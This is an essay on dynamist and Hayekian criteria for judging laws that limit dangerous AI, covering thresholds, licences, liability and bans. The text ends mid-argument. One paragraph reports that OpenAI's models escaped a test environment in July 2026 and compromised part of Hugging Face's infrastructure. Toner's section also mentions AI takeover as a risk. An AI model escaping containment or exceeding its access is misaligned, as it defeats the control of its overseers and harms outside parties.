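# Dynamist Framework Rules and Limits on Dangerous AI

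## Dynamism and the AI rules in dispute

Dynamism is the view that societies improve through decentralised trial and error, in which many people try things, others copy or criticise them, and nobody fixes the end state in advance. The process still needs rules, which dynamists want to be general and predictable. The name comes from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Postrel, an American journalist who was then editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, had trade, immigration, suburban growth and the early internet in mind. In 2025 people began using her vocabulary in the argument over artificial intelligence. Governments are now deciding what limits to put on AI systems that could do great damage, and "for or against technology" is a poor way to sort the proposals they are considering.

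### Dynamism and stasis

Postrel calls the opposite wish, to hold society still or steer it to a chosen result, "stasis." It crosses party lines. In the 1990s, the conservative Pat Buchanan and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader joined in opposing international trade, while nativists and environmentalists both opposed immigration.

Postrel divides the advocates of stasis into reactionaries and technocrats. Reactionaries want to return to a past golden age. She gave the 1950s, the Middle Ages and the time before farming as examples in an interview with Geoff Kabaservice (2025), *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*. Technocrats like the future but want it to match their plan. She thinks technocrats are the much larger group, and that their approach has been the dominant way of governing liberal democracies for more than a century.

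Seventeenth-century France offers a good example of technocracy. As Postrel told Jon Hersey in *Celebrating Progress and Combating Complacency*, the government under Louis XIV's finance minister, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, sponsored research on dyes but also prescribed how dyers must color their cloth. The two policies worked against each other, because a dyer who must use the approved method cannot experiment with a better one. This kind of stasis is compatible with economic growth. *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024) points out that technocrats may want plenty of growth, so long as it comes by a known and predictable route.

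Postrel had no separate category for technocrats when she first drew the contrast, in a 1990 article for the Washington Post. She added it for the book. The category matters for AI because few people who ask for limits on AI want a world without computers, so a dynamist who objects to their proposals will nearly always be accusing them of technocracy.

### What sort of rules

In *The Bonds of Life*, a Reason article adapted from the book, Postrel responds to opponents who often accuse dynamists of wanting no rules at all. She writes that social life would fall apart if its rules changed unpredictably, so the question is what sort of rules a society has. She begins with a list of rules by her seven-year-old niece, which includes never eating old mayonnaise and checking the depth of the water before diving. People apply maxims like these with judgement and bear the natural consequences if they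 ignore one. Postrel objects to legislators who turn equally detailed prescriptions into compulsory law without exceptions. But she told Kabaservice that she is not an anarchist and does not regard the state as the enemy.

In a passage of the book that DBx quotes on the blog Cafe Hayek, Postrel sorts the camps by the rules they look for. Reactionaries want rules that ban change, technocrats want rules that control outcomes, and dynamists want rules that let people form new ties and invent new institutions. She gives five criteria for dynamist rules:

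1. They let individuals and groups act on what they themselves know.
2. They apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways.
3. They let people make commitments that are credible, clear, lasting and enforceable.
4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback.
5. They set a framework inside which people can build competing, more specific sets of rules.

A framework rule is a general, slow-changing rule within which people make their own more specific rules and plans. Contract law is the standard example, since the same law covers a wedding caterer and a shipping line. The more specific rules are called nested rules. People can tolerate strict nested rules because they can leave for a competing set, as a student can leave a university whose code of conduct she dislikes.

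Legislators write outcome-directing rules, by contrast, to bring about a particular result, product, market structure or pace of change. One of Postrel's examples is reserving a band of radio spectrum for AM broadcasting, which prevents anyone from using it for mobile phones even if phones turn out to be the better use.

### The instruments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in a year or two, so legislators who want to regulate "frontier" models have to decide how to identify them.

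A threshold is the trigger that brings a company or a model under a law. It determines who has the duties that the rest of the law creates, but imposes none itself. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon.

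Those duties differ mainly in when the state steps in. With liability, it steps in after the damage, when a court orders whoever caused a harm to pay for it. Under strict liability, they pay even if they took reasonable care. Much of this law is old and applies to everyone, which appeals to people who distrust statutes aimed at a single technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that hundreds of such statutes are proposed each year in the United States at the federal level alone, and argues that the law must not try to keep up with technology, however fast it moves.

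Under a disclosure duty, a company may continue its work but must publish certain information or report it to a regulator. Incidents are an obvious subject for such a duty. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that OpenAI told both the public and the European Union's AI Office. A company may report an incident voluntarily, but a duty is meant to get reports from companies that would rather keep quiet.

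A licence comes earlier still, since it is permission a company must obtain before it begins an activity or releases a product. The usual model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before its maker may sell it. By May 2026 some Trump administration officials were saying they wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026).

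A ban prohibits something without offering a way to get permission. It can cover an act, such as using a model to design a pathogen, or a whole class of systems. A pause is a ban that is meant to end.

Any of these instruments can take the form of a bright-line rule or a standard. A speed limit is a bright-line rule, and a speed camera is enough to prove that a motorist drove at 80 where the limit is 70. The duty to take reasonable care is a standard. A motorist who drives at 60 through thick fog may have broken it, but a court has to weigh the fog, the traffic and the state of the road to decide. A compute threshold is a bright-line rule, while a duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse is a standard.

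Postrel comes close to this distinction when she criticises the lawyer Philip Howard, who wanted officials to apply regulations with common sense. She replies that officials lack the local knowledge to use such discretion well, and that people need general rules they can depend on. She also objects to laws that freeze categories, though, and these can be bright lines too, such as a law that treats five eight-hour days as a full-time job and four ten-hour days as something else. So a rule's form alone does not show whether it is dynamist.

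### How the question reached AI

Helen Toner's *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) brought Postrel's contrast into the AI debate. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on AI policy, had recommended Postrel's book to her. Toner, an AI policy researcher, sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Her AI Frontiers biography also lists earlier work at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, so she was criticising a community she knew well.

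Toner thought that the usual attacks on AI safety missed. Critics called its advocates anti-technology, or hostile to risk of any kind, while the people she knew were early adopters with a taste for long-shot bets. What bothered the critics, she suggested, was the advocates' liking for control, and she gave five examples of it:

- The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a paper on the possibility that some future invention would destroy civilisation unless there were constant worldwide surveillance to stop it.
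- The assumption that the world is safer with fewer leading AI projects, and perhaps safest with one.
- Efforts to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous technology in few hands.
- The push in 2023 for licences to train frontier models.
- The habit of asking people for their "theory of victory", meaning the end state they are working towards.

Only some of these could be rules. A legislature could enact surveillance, restrictions on access or a licensing scheme, and readers could check the text against Postrel's criteria. The preference for fewer projects and the talk of victory are habits of mind. They may well shape what people propose, but finding them among a bill's supporters is weak evidence about the bill. Toner herself says that AI safety is not inherently stasist, and that the community had become more worried about concentrated power over the preceding year or two.

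The other half of her argument, which is less comfortable for dynamists, is that a limit on AI can also fail them by being too weak. She reads dynamism as requiring human agency, a point that Postrel does not make directly. A world in which AI systems invented and traded while humans were dead or powerless would not count as dynamist, however lively its economy. Catastrophic misuse of AI, a takeover by AI systems or a slow surrender of human control could therefore end dynamism. But a government that prevented all this by gathering power to itself would also have failed. The 1990s disputes over trade and suburban sprawl gave dynamists little reason to consider that limits could be too weak.

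Toner finds existing ideas that fit the criteria, among them transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent audits and openly available models, though she wants some friction before a company releases a frontier model openly. She also favours building defensive technologies early, but admits that she cannot easily match that idea to any of the five criteria. Her essay frames the problem, and she says that she has no real solutions. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, includes the essay among its readings under the title *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*.

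One reply to Toner accepts the contrast but holds that dynamism is naive if it ignores speed. People learn to cooperate when they meet repeatedly under stable rules, because they have time to work out what others will do and what they would lose by cheating. If technology changes the payoffs faster than that, they cannot tell what incentives they face. Lasting commitments and nested rules, the third and fifth of Postrel's criteria, take time to develop, so very fast change would erode the conditions that dynamism needs. Alvin Toffler had warned in *Future Shock* (1970) that accelerating change would disorient whole societies. The reply also separates building more of what we know how to build, such as houses and power lines, from pushing ahead with technologies that could transform everything at once. It supports the first but calls for a collective decision before anyone creates AI smarter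 than humans.

The point about speed is strong because it uses Postrel's own criteria against unlimited acceleration. The remedy is harder to reconcile with her views. She describes stasis as a society that changes only with permission from a central authority, and a collective decision on whether to build a technology looks much like such permission. "Collective buy-in" is also not yet a rule. Someone would have to write down who decides, about what, and by which procedure, and dynamists could then argue about the result.

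Postrel herself appears to have said little about AI regulation between 2023 and 2026. She told Brink Lindsey (2024), in *Rethinking our vision for the future, with Virginia Postrel*, that she expected AI to make many white-collar jobs obsolete. That September, the first guest on her podcast was Dean Ball, a critic of AI regulation (Postrel (2024), in *Dean Ball on AI regulation*). Ball was later the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview of his own. Postrel's show notes link to Ball's attack on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, but hosting him does not show that she agrees with him. In August 2026 she discussed AI at more length with Lindsey (2026), in *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*. She predicted a slow shift towards work that needs a person's physical presence,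 and attributed public pessimism partly to fear of unemployment and partly to the long depression in journalism, which colours how reporters cover new technology. They did not discuss regulation. People who call an AI law dynamist or stasist are therefore applying her criteria for themselves, and cannot settle the matter by quoting her.

### How to judge a proposed limit

The text of a rule is a better starting point than its label, which reveals very little. For example, one licensing bill might require a regulator to license any developer who meets a published list of safety conditions, while another might let the regulator refuse a license if it thinks the market already has enough AI companies. Only the second bill gives an official power over the number of competitors.

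Each of the five criteria can then serve as a separate test. A rule may well pass some and fail others. For example, a duty to publish safety reports gives critics information they can use, but if the law also dictates every heading and method in the report, companies have little room to act on what they know.

The criteria leave two further questions open. One is whether a rule forbids a harm or steers an outcome. A law against helping anyone make a biological weapon forbids a harm, while a law that allows only three companies to train frontier models steers an outcome. Many real proposals fall between the two, such as a cap on the computation used in training. Large training runs hurt nobody in themselves, but legislators would impose the cap because of what the resulting model might do.

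The other question is whether people could learn from the harm if it happened. Postrel told Kabaservice that she sometimes describes dynamism as a form of liberalism that puts learning at the centre, where other forms put justice or freedom. For most technologies, that is a reason to wait and see. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that the best policy on AI companions, the chatbots people use for company, comes from experience, and that lawmakers who hurry cut that experience short. Their argument assumes that someone will be left to learn from what happened. An unrecoverable harm leaves no one able to correct the error, so waiting to learn from it makes no sense. Dynamists disagree about which dangers from AI, if any, are of that kind, and about how much evidence a legislator should want before treating one as if it were.

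## Postrel's five criteria as tests of a rule

Postrel drew her criteria from cases as varied as computer networks, fishing grounds and hairdressing. She warns that nobody can fully apply them to a case without understanding how it works. She sums up the rules she wants in a phrase from the legal scholar Richard Epstein, "simple rules for a complex world." In a 1999 speech quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), she described the alternative as complex regulations designed to make the world simple.

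Postrel's criteria describe whole systems of rules, and a single law may have nothing to do with some of the criteria. A speed limit, for example, neither helps people make binding promises nor stops them from doing so. A law should therefore fail a test only if it obstructs what the criterion is meant to protect.

### Acting on one's own knowledge

In 1966 the British hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York, where the state would not let him practise until he took a test that required finger waving, reverse pincurling and a haircut that thins the hair as it cuts. He thought all three had gone out of fashion with silent films, and he was famous for precision cuts that freed women from that kind of styling. He refused to take the test, and the regulators eventually promised to change it.

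In the Reason article, Postrel argues that hairdressers and their customers know things that no outside official can find out, partly because much of it is taste. This is the "knowledge problem." She does not say that the officials were stupid, and many people at the time shared their opinion of Sassoon's hairstyles. Thirty years later, JoAnne Cornwell, a hairstylist and professor, was suing California over a similar mistake. The state applied licensing requirements built around chemical treatments to people who only braid and lock hair.

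To apply this test to an AI law, one can ask whether the law lets developers choose how to make a system safe. A statute that listed the exact tests every company must run would fail in the same way as the New York exam. Engineers who knew of a better test would still have to spend their time on the old one. It would be better to require companies to check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but let them choose the method.

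Another of Postrel's cases makes the test less comfortable for AI companies. In 1985 Chip Morningstar and his colleagues built Habitat, an online world for owners of the Commodore 64 home computer. Although they controlled every rule, the users still surprised them. A few users noticed that one machine sold dolls for 75 tokens while another, in a different region, bought them for 100. They traded dolls for hours until they could afford crystal balls at 18,000 tokens, which they resold for 30,000. Habitat's money supply quintupled overnight.

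Postrel treats this as a warning to rule-makers, but Morningstar's team were also software developers who did not know what people could do with their own product. An AI company knows far more about its model than a legislator does, but it may still learn about dangerous uses from the people who find them. Toner counts transparency under this criterion because it gives outsiders information they can act on.

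### Simple, generic units

A shipping container can go from a ship to a truck to a train without anyone unpacking it, whether it holds chainsaws or Barbie dolls. The internet's basic protocols, TCP and IP, similarly move packets between incompatible networks whatever the packets contain. This let people later use the internet for things its designers had never imagined.

The legal equivalent is a contract between Epstein's "A and B," two people whose nationality, age, race and sex are unknown. Postrel contrasts this with status, the older arrangement in which birth determines what people owe one another. Her worst example of a failure is the American South in the late nineteenth century. Railroads sold first-class tickets to black passengers, who successfully sued to have them honoured. Southern legislatures then required segregated cars, so race determined where passengers sat, whatever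 ticket they had bought.

An AI law should describe whom or what it covers in terms that would still make sense if the technology changed. A law about "chatbots" may miss a system that writes software and moves money without chatting to anyone. Even "the model" is an unstable category, because developers now adjust their models almost every week, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

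Danger makes this criterion harder to apply. Shipping containers are useful because crane operators can ignore what is inside, but a legislator worried about biological weapons cannot ignore what a model does. Still, a generic rule at one level can coexist with a more specific rule at another. Customs officers open containers, and fraud by email is a crime even though the internet carries fraudulent messages like any others. The more specific rule works best when it describes a kind of conduct or danger, and worst when it describes a particular product on sale at the time of drafting.

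### Commitments people can rely on

The economist Hernando de Soto and his team found that starting a small garment factory legally in Peru took 289 days, 11 permits and $1,231, which was 32 times the monthly minimum living wage. Poor Peruvians responded by working outside the law. This informal economy had built almost half of Lima's housing and accounted for about half of the country's employment when de Soto published his findings in 1989.

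De Soto also found that these people suffered from having too little law. Without a secure title, they could not mortgage their land, and they were wary of renting out a room in case the tenant claimed to own it. He imagines setting up a button factory with a friend. He has the machine and the skill, the friend has the sales contacts, and they agree to split the proceeds 60-40. Since neither can enforce the deal, the friend goes into business with a relative instead, and the relative makes worse buttons. Postrel concludes that people have to be able to commit themselves before they can experiment together.

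Having no law at all can therefore fail this test. Suppose an AI company promises to stop training if its own tests find a dangerous capability. A rival that wants to make the same promise has little reason to rely on this one unless somebody can enforce it. A law that made such promises binding would pass the test. Toner sees independent audits as useful for a similar reason, since an auditor can check whether a company has kept its promise.

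A law would fail this test if it let an official decide case by case what counts as "adequate" safety, without published guidance. It would also fail if the legislature rewrote it every year. In both cases, the company, its insurer and anyone it injured would have to guess at their legal rights and obligations.

### Criticism and competition

Postrel writes that the ability to resist collusion against new ideas is perhaps the most distinctive feature of a dynamic system. She distinguishes criticism by expression, which is saying that something is wrong, from criticism by example, which is offering something better. Toyota's faster die changes are an example of the second kind. In 1970 Toyota learned that Volkswagen could change the dies on a 1,000-ton press in two hours, half the time Toyota needed. Toyota beat Volkswagen's time after six months of work and eventually got the change down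 to three minutes. American carmakers, who would have thought this impossible, then had to compete with it.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg describes business investments as experiments. In his account, capitalist economies spread the authority to invest among many people, who gain if they are right, lose heavily if they are wrong, and cannot stop everyone else from proving them wrong.

These conditions suggest checking whether an AI law protects companies from being proved wrong or from the consequences of being wrong. If established companies sat on the board that approved new ones, they could keep out competitors who might prove them wrong. If the government guaranteed one company's funding, that company would not lose much by being wrong. Postrel adds that nobody should have the privilege of experimenting while insulated from failure. Taken literally, this counts against both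 a statute that frees AI developers from paying for the damage they cause and one that shuts out their competitors.

One of Rosenberg's conditions may fail even if no legislator interferes. Someone who launches a bad detergent mostly loses their own money, but a developer whose model helps someone start an epidemic can lose only what it owns, and strangers bear the rest of the loss. Such developers would still learn from competition what customers like, but competition would be a poor way for them to learn how much risk to take.

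### Rules within rules

The last criterion concerns who may make further rules. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were catching too many fish and sometimes fighting over the best fishing sites. Members of the local cooperative experimented for more than a decade with ways of sharing them. In the scheme they settled on, each boat gets two turns at each site during the year, and the sites are far enough apart that nobody blocks a neighbour's nets. The scheme needs little policing, because fishers arriving for their turn at a good site will find anyone who has taken it.

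Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied the scheme, thought that central officials could not have designed it without assigning full-time staff to fish there for a long time. National law only allowed cooperatives to make such arrangements, and the local authorities accepted the list of sites each year.

Postrel does not object to the scheme's strictness. She also does not mind if McDonald's wants identical menus everywhere or a basketball coach allows only one set of plays, as long as there is competition. By the same reasoning, a hospital could forbid its doctors to use AI for diagnosis, and an AI company could require two signatures before every training run. Patients and engineers who disliked these rules could go elsewhere, but not if a national legislature imposed the same rules on everyone.

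An AI law passes this test if companies, professions or insurers can write more specific rules within it and people who dislike one set of rules can switch to another. It fails if it imposes a single detailed code with a single body to interpret it. Toner suggests that a system of competing auditors might be such a nested framework.

The freedom to leave mainly protects the people who have joined. In Alanya, the fishers who wrote the rules would themselves lose their living if the fish ran out. But if someone used an AI system to attack a town's water supply, the residents would never have joined the developer's safety scheme, so they could not protect themselves by leaving it. A nested code whose failures hurt outsiders needs another check too.

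### Layers that change at different speeds

Postrel explains how strict and general rules fit together using Stewart Brand's *How Buildings Learn*. Brand divides a building into six layers that change at different speeds. From slowest to fastest, they are the site (which hardly changes), the structure, the outer skin, services such as wiring and plumbing, the interior layout, and "stuff" such as furniture. In a well-designed building, these layers can change separately, so a plumber can replace a pipe without digging up the foundations.

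Brand adapted the idea from Frank Duffy's "shearing layers" and later extended it to civilisations, as the diagrams in Dubberly Design Office's *Pace Layers Models* (2022) show. In those diagrams, fashion and commerce change quickly, while governance is one of the slower layers. *The Culture Layer* (2021) quotes Brand's summary: "Fast learns, slow remembers." The fast layers try things out, and the slow ones keep some of the results and set limits on the next attempt.

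Deeper rules should therefore change more slowly, and they must be more general. A detailed rule that nobody can easily change will soon be wrong. If an international treaty specified an amount of training computation, every country would have to agree before anyone could change it. One quick way to check an AI bill is to find the word or number that will go out of date first, then see who could change it and how long that would take.

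Legislators often solve this problem by leaving the number to a regulator. The number is then easier to correct, but it is also easier to change for a bad reason, and companies can rely on it less. Layering the rules this way therefore makes the commitments test harder to meet. Postrel would prefer that people write the fast-changing rules for themselves, as the fishers did. Her examples do not show whether AI companies would write good rules when the people at risk are mostly outsiders.

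### Hayek's account of law

The economist Friedrich Hayek, who made the knowledge problem famous, had his own list of what a proper law must be. Hayek (1960), in *The Constitution of Liberty*, gives three requirements:

- A law must be general and look forward. It deals with future cases that nobody can yet identify, and it names no particular person, place or object.
- People must know the law and be able to predict how courts will apply it. Hayek judges this by the disputes that never reach a court because the answer is already clear.
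- The law must apply equally to everyone.

Free people used to boast, he adds, that they needed nobody's permission as long as they kept within the known law.

Hayek also thought that laws should be independent of particular ends. In *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (1968), he explains this with two Greek words. *Nomos* is a universal rule of conduct that applies whatever its effect in a particular case, such as the rule against theft. *Thesis* is a rule that applies only to particular people or serves the rulers' purposes, such as a ministry's instructions to its staff. Hayek accepts that every organisation needs rules of the second type, but he opposes running a whole society as though it were an organisation.

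The philosopher Michael Oakeshott named two kinds of society. A nomocracy rests on general rules and has no common goal, while a teleocracy directs its members towards particular ends. Ball uses this distinction to argue that AI governance needs a process for solving problems more than it needs a goal.

Legislators can still have a purpose in mind. Hayek expected them to, and he accepted bans on certain poisonous substances. The test is whether people can obey the rule while pursuing their own purposes. Someone who obeys a law against helping others make nerve gas can still run any other sort of business, but a company told to build whichever models the government's industrial plan requires is serving the government's purpose.

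Equality is a more difficult criterion, as a German tariff from 1902 shows. It set a special rate of duty for brown or dappled cows reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent at least one month every summer at 800 metres or more. The wording was general, but it singled out Alpine cattle and let Germany get around a promise to treat its trading partners alike. Similarly, a law for AI developers above a certain size may name no company yet cover only three, all known to every legislator.

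One could reply that altitude has nothing to do with the proper purpose of a tariff, while a model's size may be related to how dangerous it is. Hayek thought that requiring distinctions to be relevant did little more than evade the question, and he admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory test. The reply is still useful because the law's supporters must then explain how the chosen feature relates to the danger.

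Much of Hayek's list overlaps with Postrel's. *Principles or Expediency?* (Hayek, 1971) describes liberty as a condition in which everyone may use their own knowledge for their own purposes, restrained only by universal rules, which is very close to Postrel's first criterion. Hayek's demand for generality resembles her generic units, and his demand for certainty supports the commitments she wants people to be able to make.

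Hayek's requirements mostly concern the form of a law, so a bad law can meet them. Suppose a legislature forbade everyone to release any software until ten years after writing it. The law would be general, predictable and equal for all, but it would fail Postrel's test of criticism and competition, because nobody could offer a better program in time to matter. Hayek's list is stronger on equality, which Postrel never makes a separate criterion.

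Hayek and Postrel also have different attitudes to the unknown. In the 1968 essay Hayek defends taboos, and says that avoiding actions with unforeseeable consequences is as important to successful action as positive knowledge. He grants in a footnote that knowledge grows largely because some people overstep these limits, but he thinks many more of them probably died or endangered others than added to what we know. Postrel's article contains nothing like this. People who cite Hayek against all AI regulation may be surprised by his caution here. Their best answer is that he was defending inhibitions that societies had acquired over a long time, and a new statute on AI has no such history.

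Hayek's requirements also apply only when a government coerces people. A government that funds vaccine research or better computer security is not imposing a rule on anyone, apart from the taxes involved. This may be why Toner had trouble fitting defensive technology into Postrel's criteria, which are meant for judging rules.

### Contract law and the hairdressing licence

Judging two familiar laws by all five tests shows how they work together. The licence here is the one Sassoon met in 1966.

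| Test | Contract law | New York's hairdressing licence |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | People decide what to promise and at what price. | Applicants must demonstrate techniques that officials have chosen. |
| Generic units | Any A can deal with any B. | Hairdressing is a fixed trade with a fixed set of skills. |
| Commitments | Courts enforce promises, though going to court costs money. | Someone who passes knows that she may work. |
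| Criticism and competition | New businesses can make deals and win customers, but some contracts silence critics or keep out rivals. | Newcomers can complain, but cannot practise until they have shown the old techniques. |
| Nested frameworks | People write their own detailed terms and can look for a different partner. | One exam covers the state, and avoiding it means working elsewhere. |

Contract law does much better, but its record on criticism is mixed. If a court enforces a confidentiality agreement that forbids an engineer to tell anyone about a danger she has found, it upholds a commitment but suppresses criticism. Whistleblower laws protect the criticism instead, by making some promises unenforceable. Postrel would probably accept such laws in some form, but her criteria do not specify which promises a legislator should override.

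The licence meets some of the criteria. Its requirements were clear enough for people to plan around. Sassoon was also free to complain about the test, and his complaints worked. But the state obstructed criticism by example, since he could not lawfully practise his own style in New York until he had proved he could do the old ones.

New York could have improved the licence by testing only hygiene and the safe use of chemicals, and by exempting hairdressers who used no chemicals. That would have left hairdressers free to use what they knew about hair. Those who weren't exempt would still have needed an official's approval before starting work, and they would all have taken the same exam.

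A licence to store explosives also covers a fixed category of activity, requires an official's approval in advance, and doesn't let anyone choose a competing set of rules. It would score about as badly as the improved hairdressing licence, but hardly anyone would want to treat the two alike.

### Danger to third parties, and mixed results

The two licences differ in the danger to other people, which none of the five criteria covers. Postrel does expect the state to stop violence. She approves of the British authorities for enforcing the law against the Luddites, who attacked machinery, and for protecting the novelist Salman Rushdie. But she uses both cases to show how governments protect new ideas from people who would silence them by force, and does not discuss accidents or reckless behaviour.

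When Postrel does discuss safety, the danger is mostly to the people who use a product. A review with the same title as her book, *The Future and Its Enemies*, quotes her objections to compulsory air bags, which injured some children and small adults, and to the FDA's 1992 moratorium on silicone breast implants. Most of her niece's maxims concern danger to oneself, such as the one against eating old mayonnaise. But the list also includes never leaving a thumbtack where someone will sit on it, which protects other people.

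Epstein, whose phrase Postrel borrowed, does have a rule about harm. He argues in *Simple Rules for a Complex World* that a legal order needs only six principles, and the first four govern ordinary social life. People own themselves, may acquire things that nobody owns, may make contracts, and are answerable under tort law for the wrongs they do to others. He wants so few principles because complicated law tends to give decisions to people who lack the necessary information and have interests of their own, according to a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's notice of the book.

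The rule about harm follows from the others. In *Simple Rules for Open Markets*, a lecture on the book, Epstein (1996) explains that people's rights over their bodies and property would mean little unless everyone else had a duty not to injure them or take what they own. Postrel may have taken this for granted. Her examples rely on secure property and enforceable contracts, both of which are hard to imagine where people can injure one another freely.

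Even so, a legislator dealing with AI needs to know how that duty works, and a short rule may not be simple. Feldman, in a review also titled *Simple Rules for a Complex World*, objects that neither Epstein's definition of simplicity nor his chosen rules are particularly transparent. "Do not injure others" is only four words long, but courts still have to decide what counts as an injury, who caused it, and how much risk one person may impose on another before anyone is hurt. Most proposals to limit dangerous AI concern that kind of risk, and Postrel's criteria don't help legislators decide how much of it to allow.

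Postrel also doesn't explain how to judge a law that passes three tests and fails two. At one point she writes that any dynamic, learning system must follow these principles, which seems to mean that a law is unacceptable if it fails even one test. Very few laws would pass all five, and even contract law might not, because it enforces confidentiality agreements.

It seems more sensible to give some failures more weight than others, and Postrel's remark about resisting collusion suggests starting with criticism and competition. If people can openly criticize a law and try alternatives to it, they will probably find and fix its other faults. If they can't, a badly chosen category or an obsolete test may stay in force for decades. On this view, a law that silences critics or rules out every alternative is worse than one that prescribes a clumsy method. Someone struck by de Soto's account of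 Peru might put enforceable commitments first instead, because people there could see what was wrong with the law but still couldn't rely on promises.

Putting criticism first also assumes that people will have time to correct a mistake. Sassoon could spend months arguing with the regulators, and the worst that could happen in the meantime was that hairdressers would style a lot of hair in finger waves.

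## Whether a general rule may forbid a dangerous act

A law against whistling can meet Hayek's formal requirements as well as a law against murder does. Likewise, a ban on using AI to design a pathogen and a ban on all use of AI would both apply equally to everyone and be known in advance. Someone who accepts only the first ban therefore needs a reason based on what the laws forbid.

### Hamowy against Hayek

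Ronald Hamowy, a fellow at the University of Chicago, raised this problem in 1961 in *Hayek's Concept of Freedom* (reprinted 1981), a review of Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). Hayek had claimed that people who obey general, abstract rules are not subject to anyone else's will and are therefore free. Hamowy imagines a law that enslaves every male citizen for two years at some point between the ages of 18 and 36. The law singles out no particular man, and everyone can foresee it. It also fairly describes conscription, which Hayek had accepted because he thought its predictability removes most of the evil of coercion.

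Hamowy argues that, by the same reasoning, a government could interfere with many of the most basic freedoms as long as it treated everyone the same. He adds in a footnote that critics of a trade restriction would have only economic arguments left, such as that it made people poorer, because on Hayek's terms it would not make them less free.

Hayek answered that summer in *Freedom and Coercion* (reprinted 1981). He admitted that general rules can be highly oppressive, especially towards religious dissenters, and that Prohibition might be another example. He doubted, though, that legislatures would pass laws like Prohibition if they could grant no exceptions. (The American version had exceptions for sacramental wine and medicinal whiskey.)

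Hayek thought governments should use coercion only to prevent worse coercion, fraud or violence by others. But if that were the only test, someone would have to decide in each case whether force was necessary, and everyone else would depend on that person's opinion. Hayek considered this one of the worst kinds of coercion. He therefore wanted governments to act only under general rules known in advance, and to justify those rules only as a way to prevent worse coercion. Conscription could meet both requirements if it kept out an invader, and he believed that the Swiss owed their long freedom to it.

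The ban on whistling fails Hayek's test once he adds the condition about purpose. Hamowy was right that generality is not enough, and Hayek agreed with him. Part of Hamowy's objection still stands, because the condition sets no limit on how much coercion a government may use to prevent something worse. In a book on Hayek's philosophy, Hoy (1984) similarly criticizes Hayek for considering the type of coercion but ignoring the amount.

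Hamowy later went further, arguing in *Law and the Liberal Society* (1978) that a government under Hayek's rule of law guarantees freedom no better than one with broad discretionary powers. That seems too strong, because legislators who must live under their own ban have more reason to be careful than an official who picks her targets.

Hayek's condition has a more specific gap when applied to dangerous AI. It refers to coercion, fraud and violence, which people commit deliberately. A company whose model helps a stranger start an epidemic has coerced nobody and may have tried hard to prevent such misuse.

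### Poisons, smoke and other people's property

Postrel's remarks on property do not fill this gap. She writes in her Reason article that someone who buys a house also gets the hedge and the plumbing, and that if the seller's friends let themselves in with their old keys, both they and the seller are in trouble. She does not discuss whether the new owner may keep something dangerous there, such as dynamite in the garage.

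Hayek had come closer to the question in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he argues that a government may restrict methods of production without damaging competition. It may, for example, prohibit certain poisonous substances or require special precautions in their use. The restriction must affect all potential producers equally, and the government must not use it to control prices or quantities indirectly. Hayek opposes any attempt to control the price or quantity of particular goods, because prices would no longer reflect changing circumstances and people could not use them as a guide. If a restriction meets both conditions, he writes, the only question is whether its advantages are greater than its social costs.

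A law requiring every AI developer to block requests for help with nerve agents would restrict a method in Hayek's sense. If a ministry instead issued a fixed number of training permits each year, it would be controlling a quantity, even if safety were the law's only stated purpose.

Officials who try to answer Hayek's question by weighing a ban's advantages against its disadvantages face Postrel's knowledge problem. The problem is less serious for a ban on poison than for a hairdressing exam, because almost everyone wants to avoid being poisoned. But legislators also have to estimate what people would have done with the banned thing, and for a general-purpose technology such as AI, that may well be the harder part.

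Hayek also recognises that owners do not always pay for the damage they cause. Factory smoke, for example, affects people who never agreed to accept it in exchange for compensation. He accepts direct regulation in such cases, warning only that this does not justify suppressing competition where it works.

Epstein takes a similar view. *Modern Environmentalists Overreach* (Epstein, 2014) argues that the law can properly constrain pollution by people, through either regulation or private lawsuits, and rejects leaving it to the market. In *Beware of Prods and Pleas*, Epstein defends the traditional division of work, in which victims sue over large, concentrated harms and government agencies deal directly with diffuse ones. But he does not want the law to stop every annoyance. According to a review in Reason, he thinks an absolute principle of "do no harm" would lead neighbours to demand relief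 from falling leaves and slammed car doors.

Epstein's division works better for smoke than for the worst dangers from AI. An epidemic started with a model's help would be a disaster for each victim, as a concentrated harm is, but it could have millions of victims, who might never learn which model was used. The division also depends on how widely a harm is spread, so it doesn't settle how early the law may intervene.

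### Nozick on forbidding a risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary. He asks why the law should forbid people to cross it without consent, rather than let them cross and make them pay compensation afterward.

One reason is that some people expect to get away with it. Suppose an act brings a gain of G, and there is a probability p that the authorities catch whoever did it. That person must then compensate the victim (C), go through the ordeal of arrest and trial (D), and pay for the investigation and the court (E). The prospect of paying will probably not deter people if

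p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G

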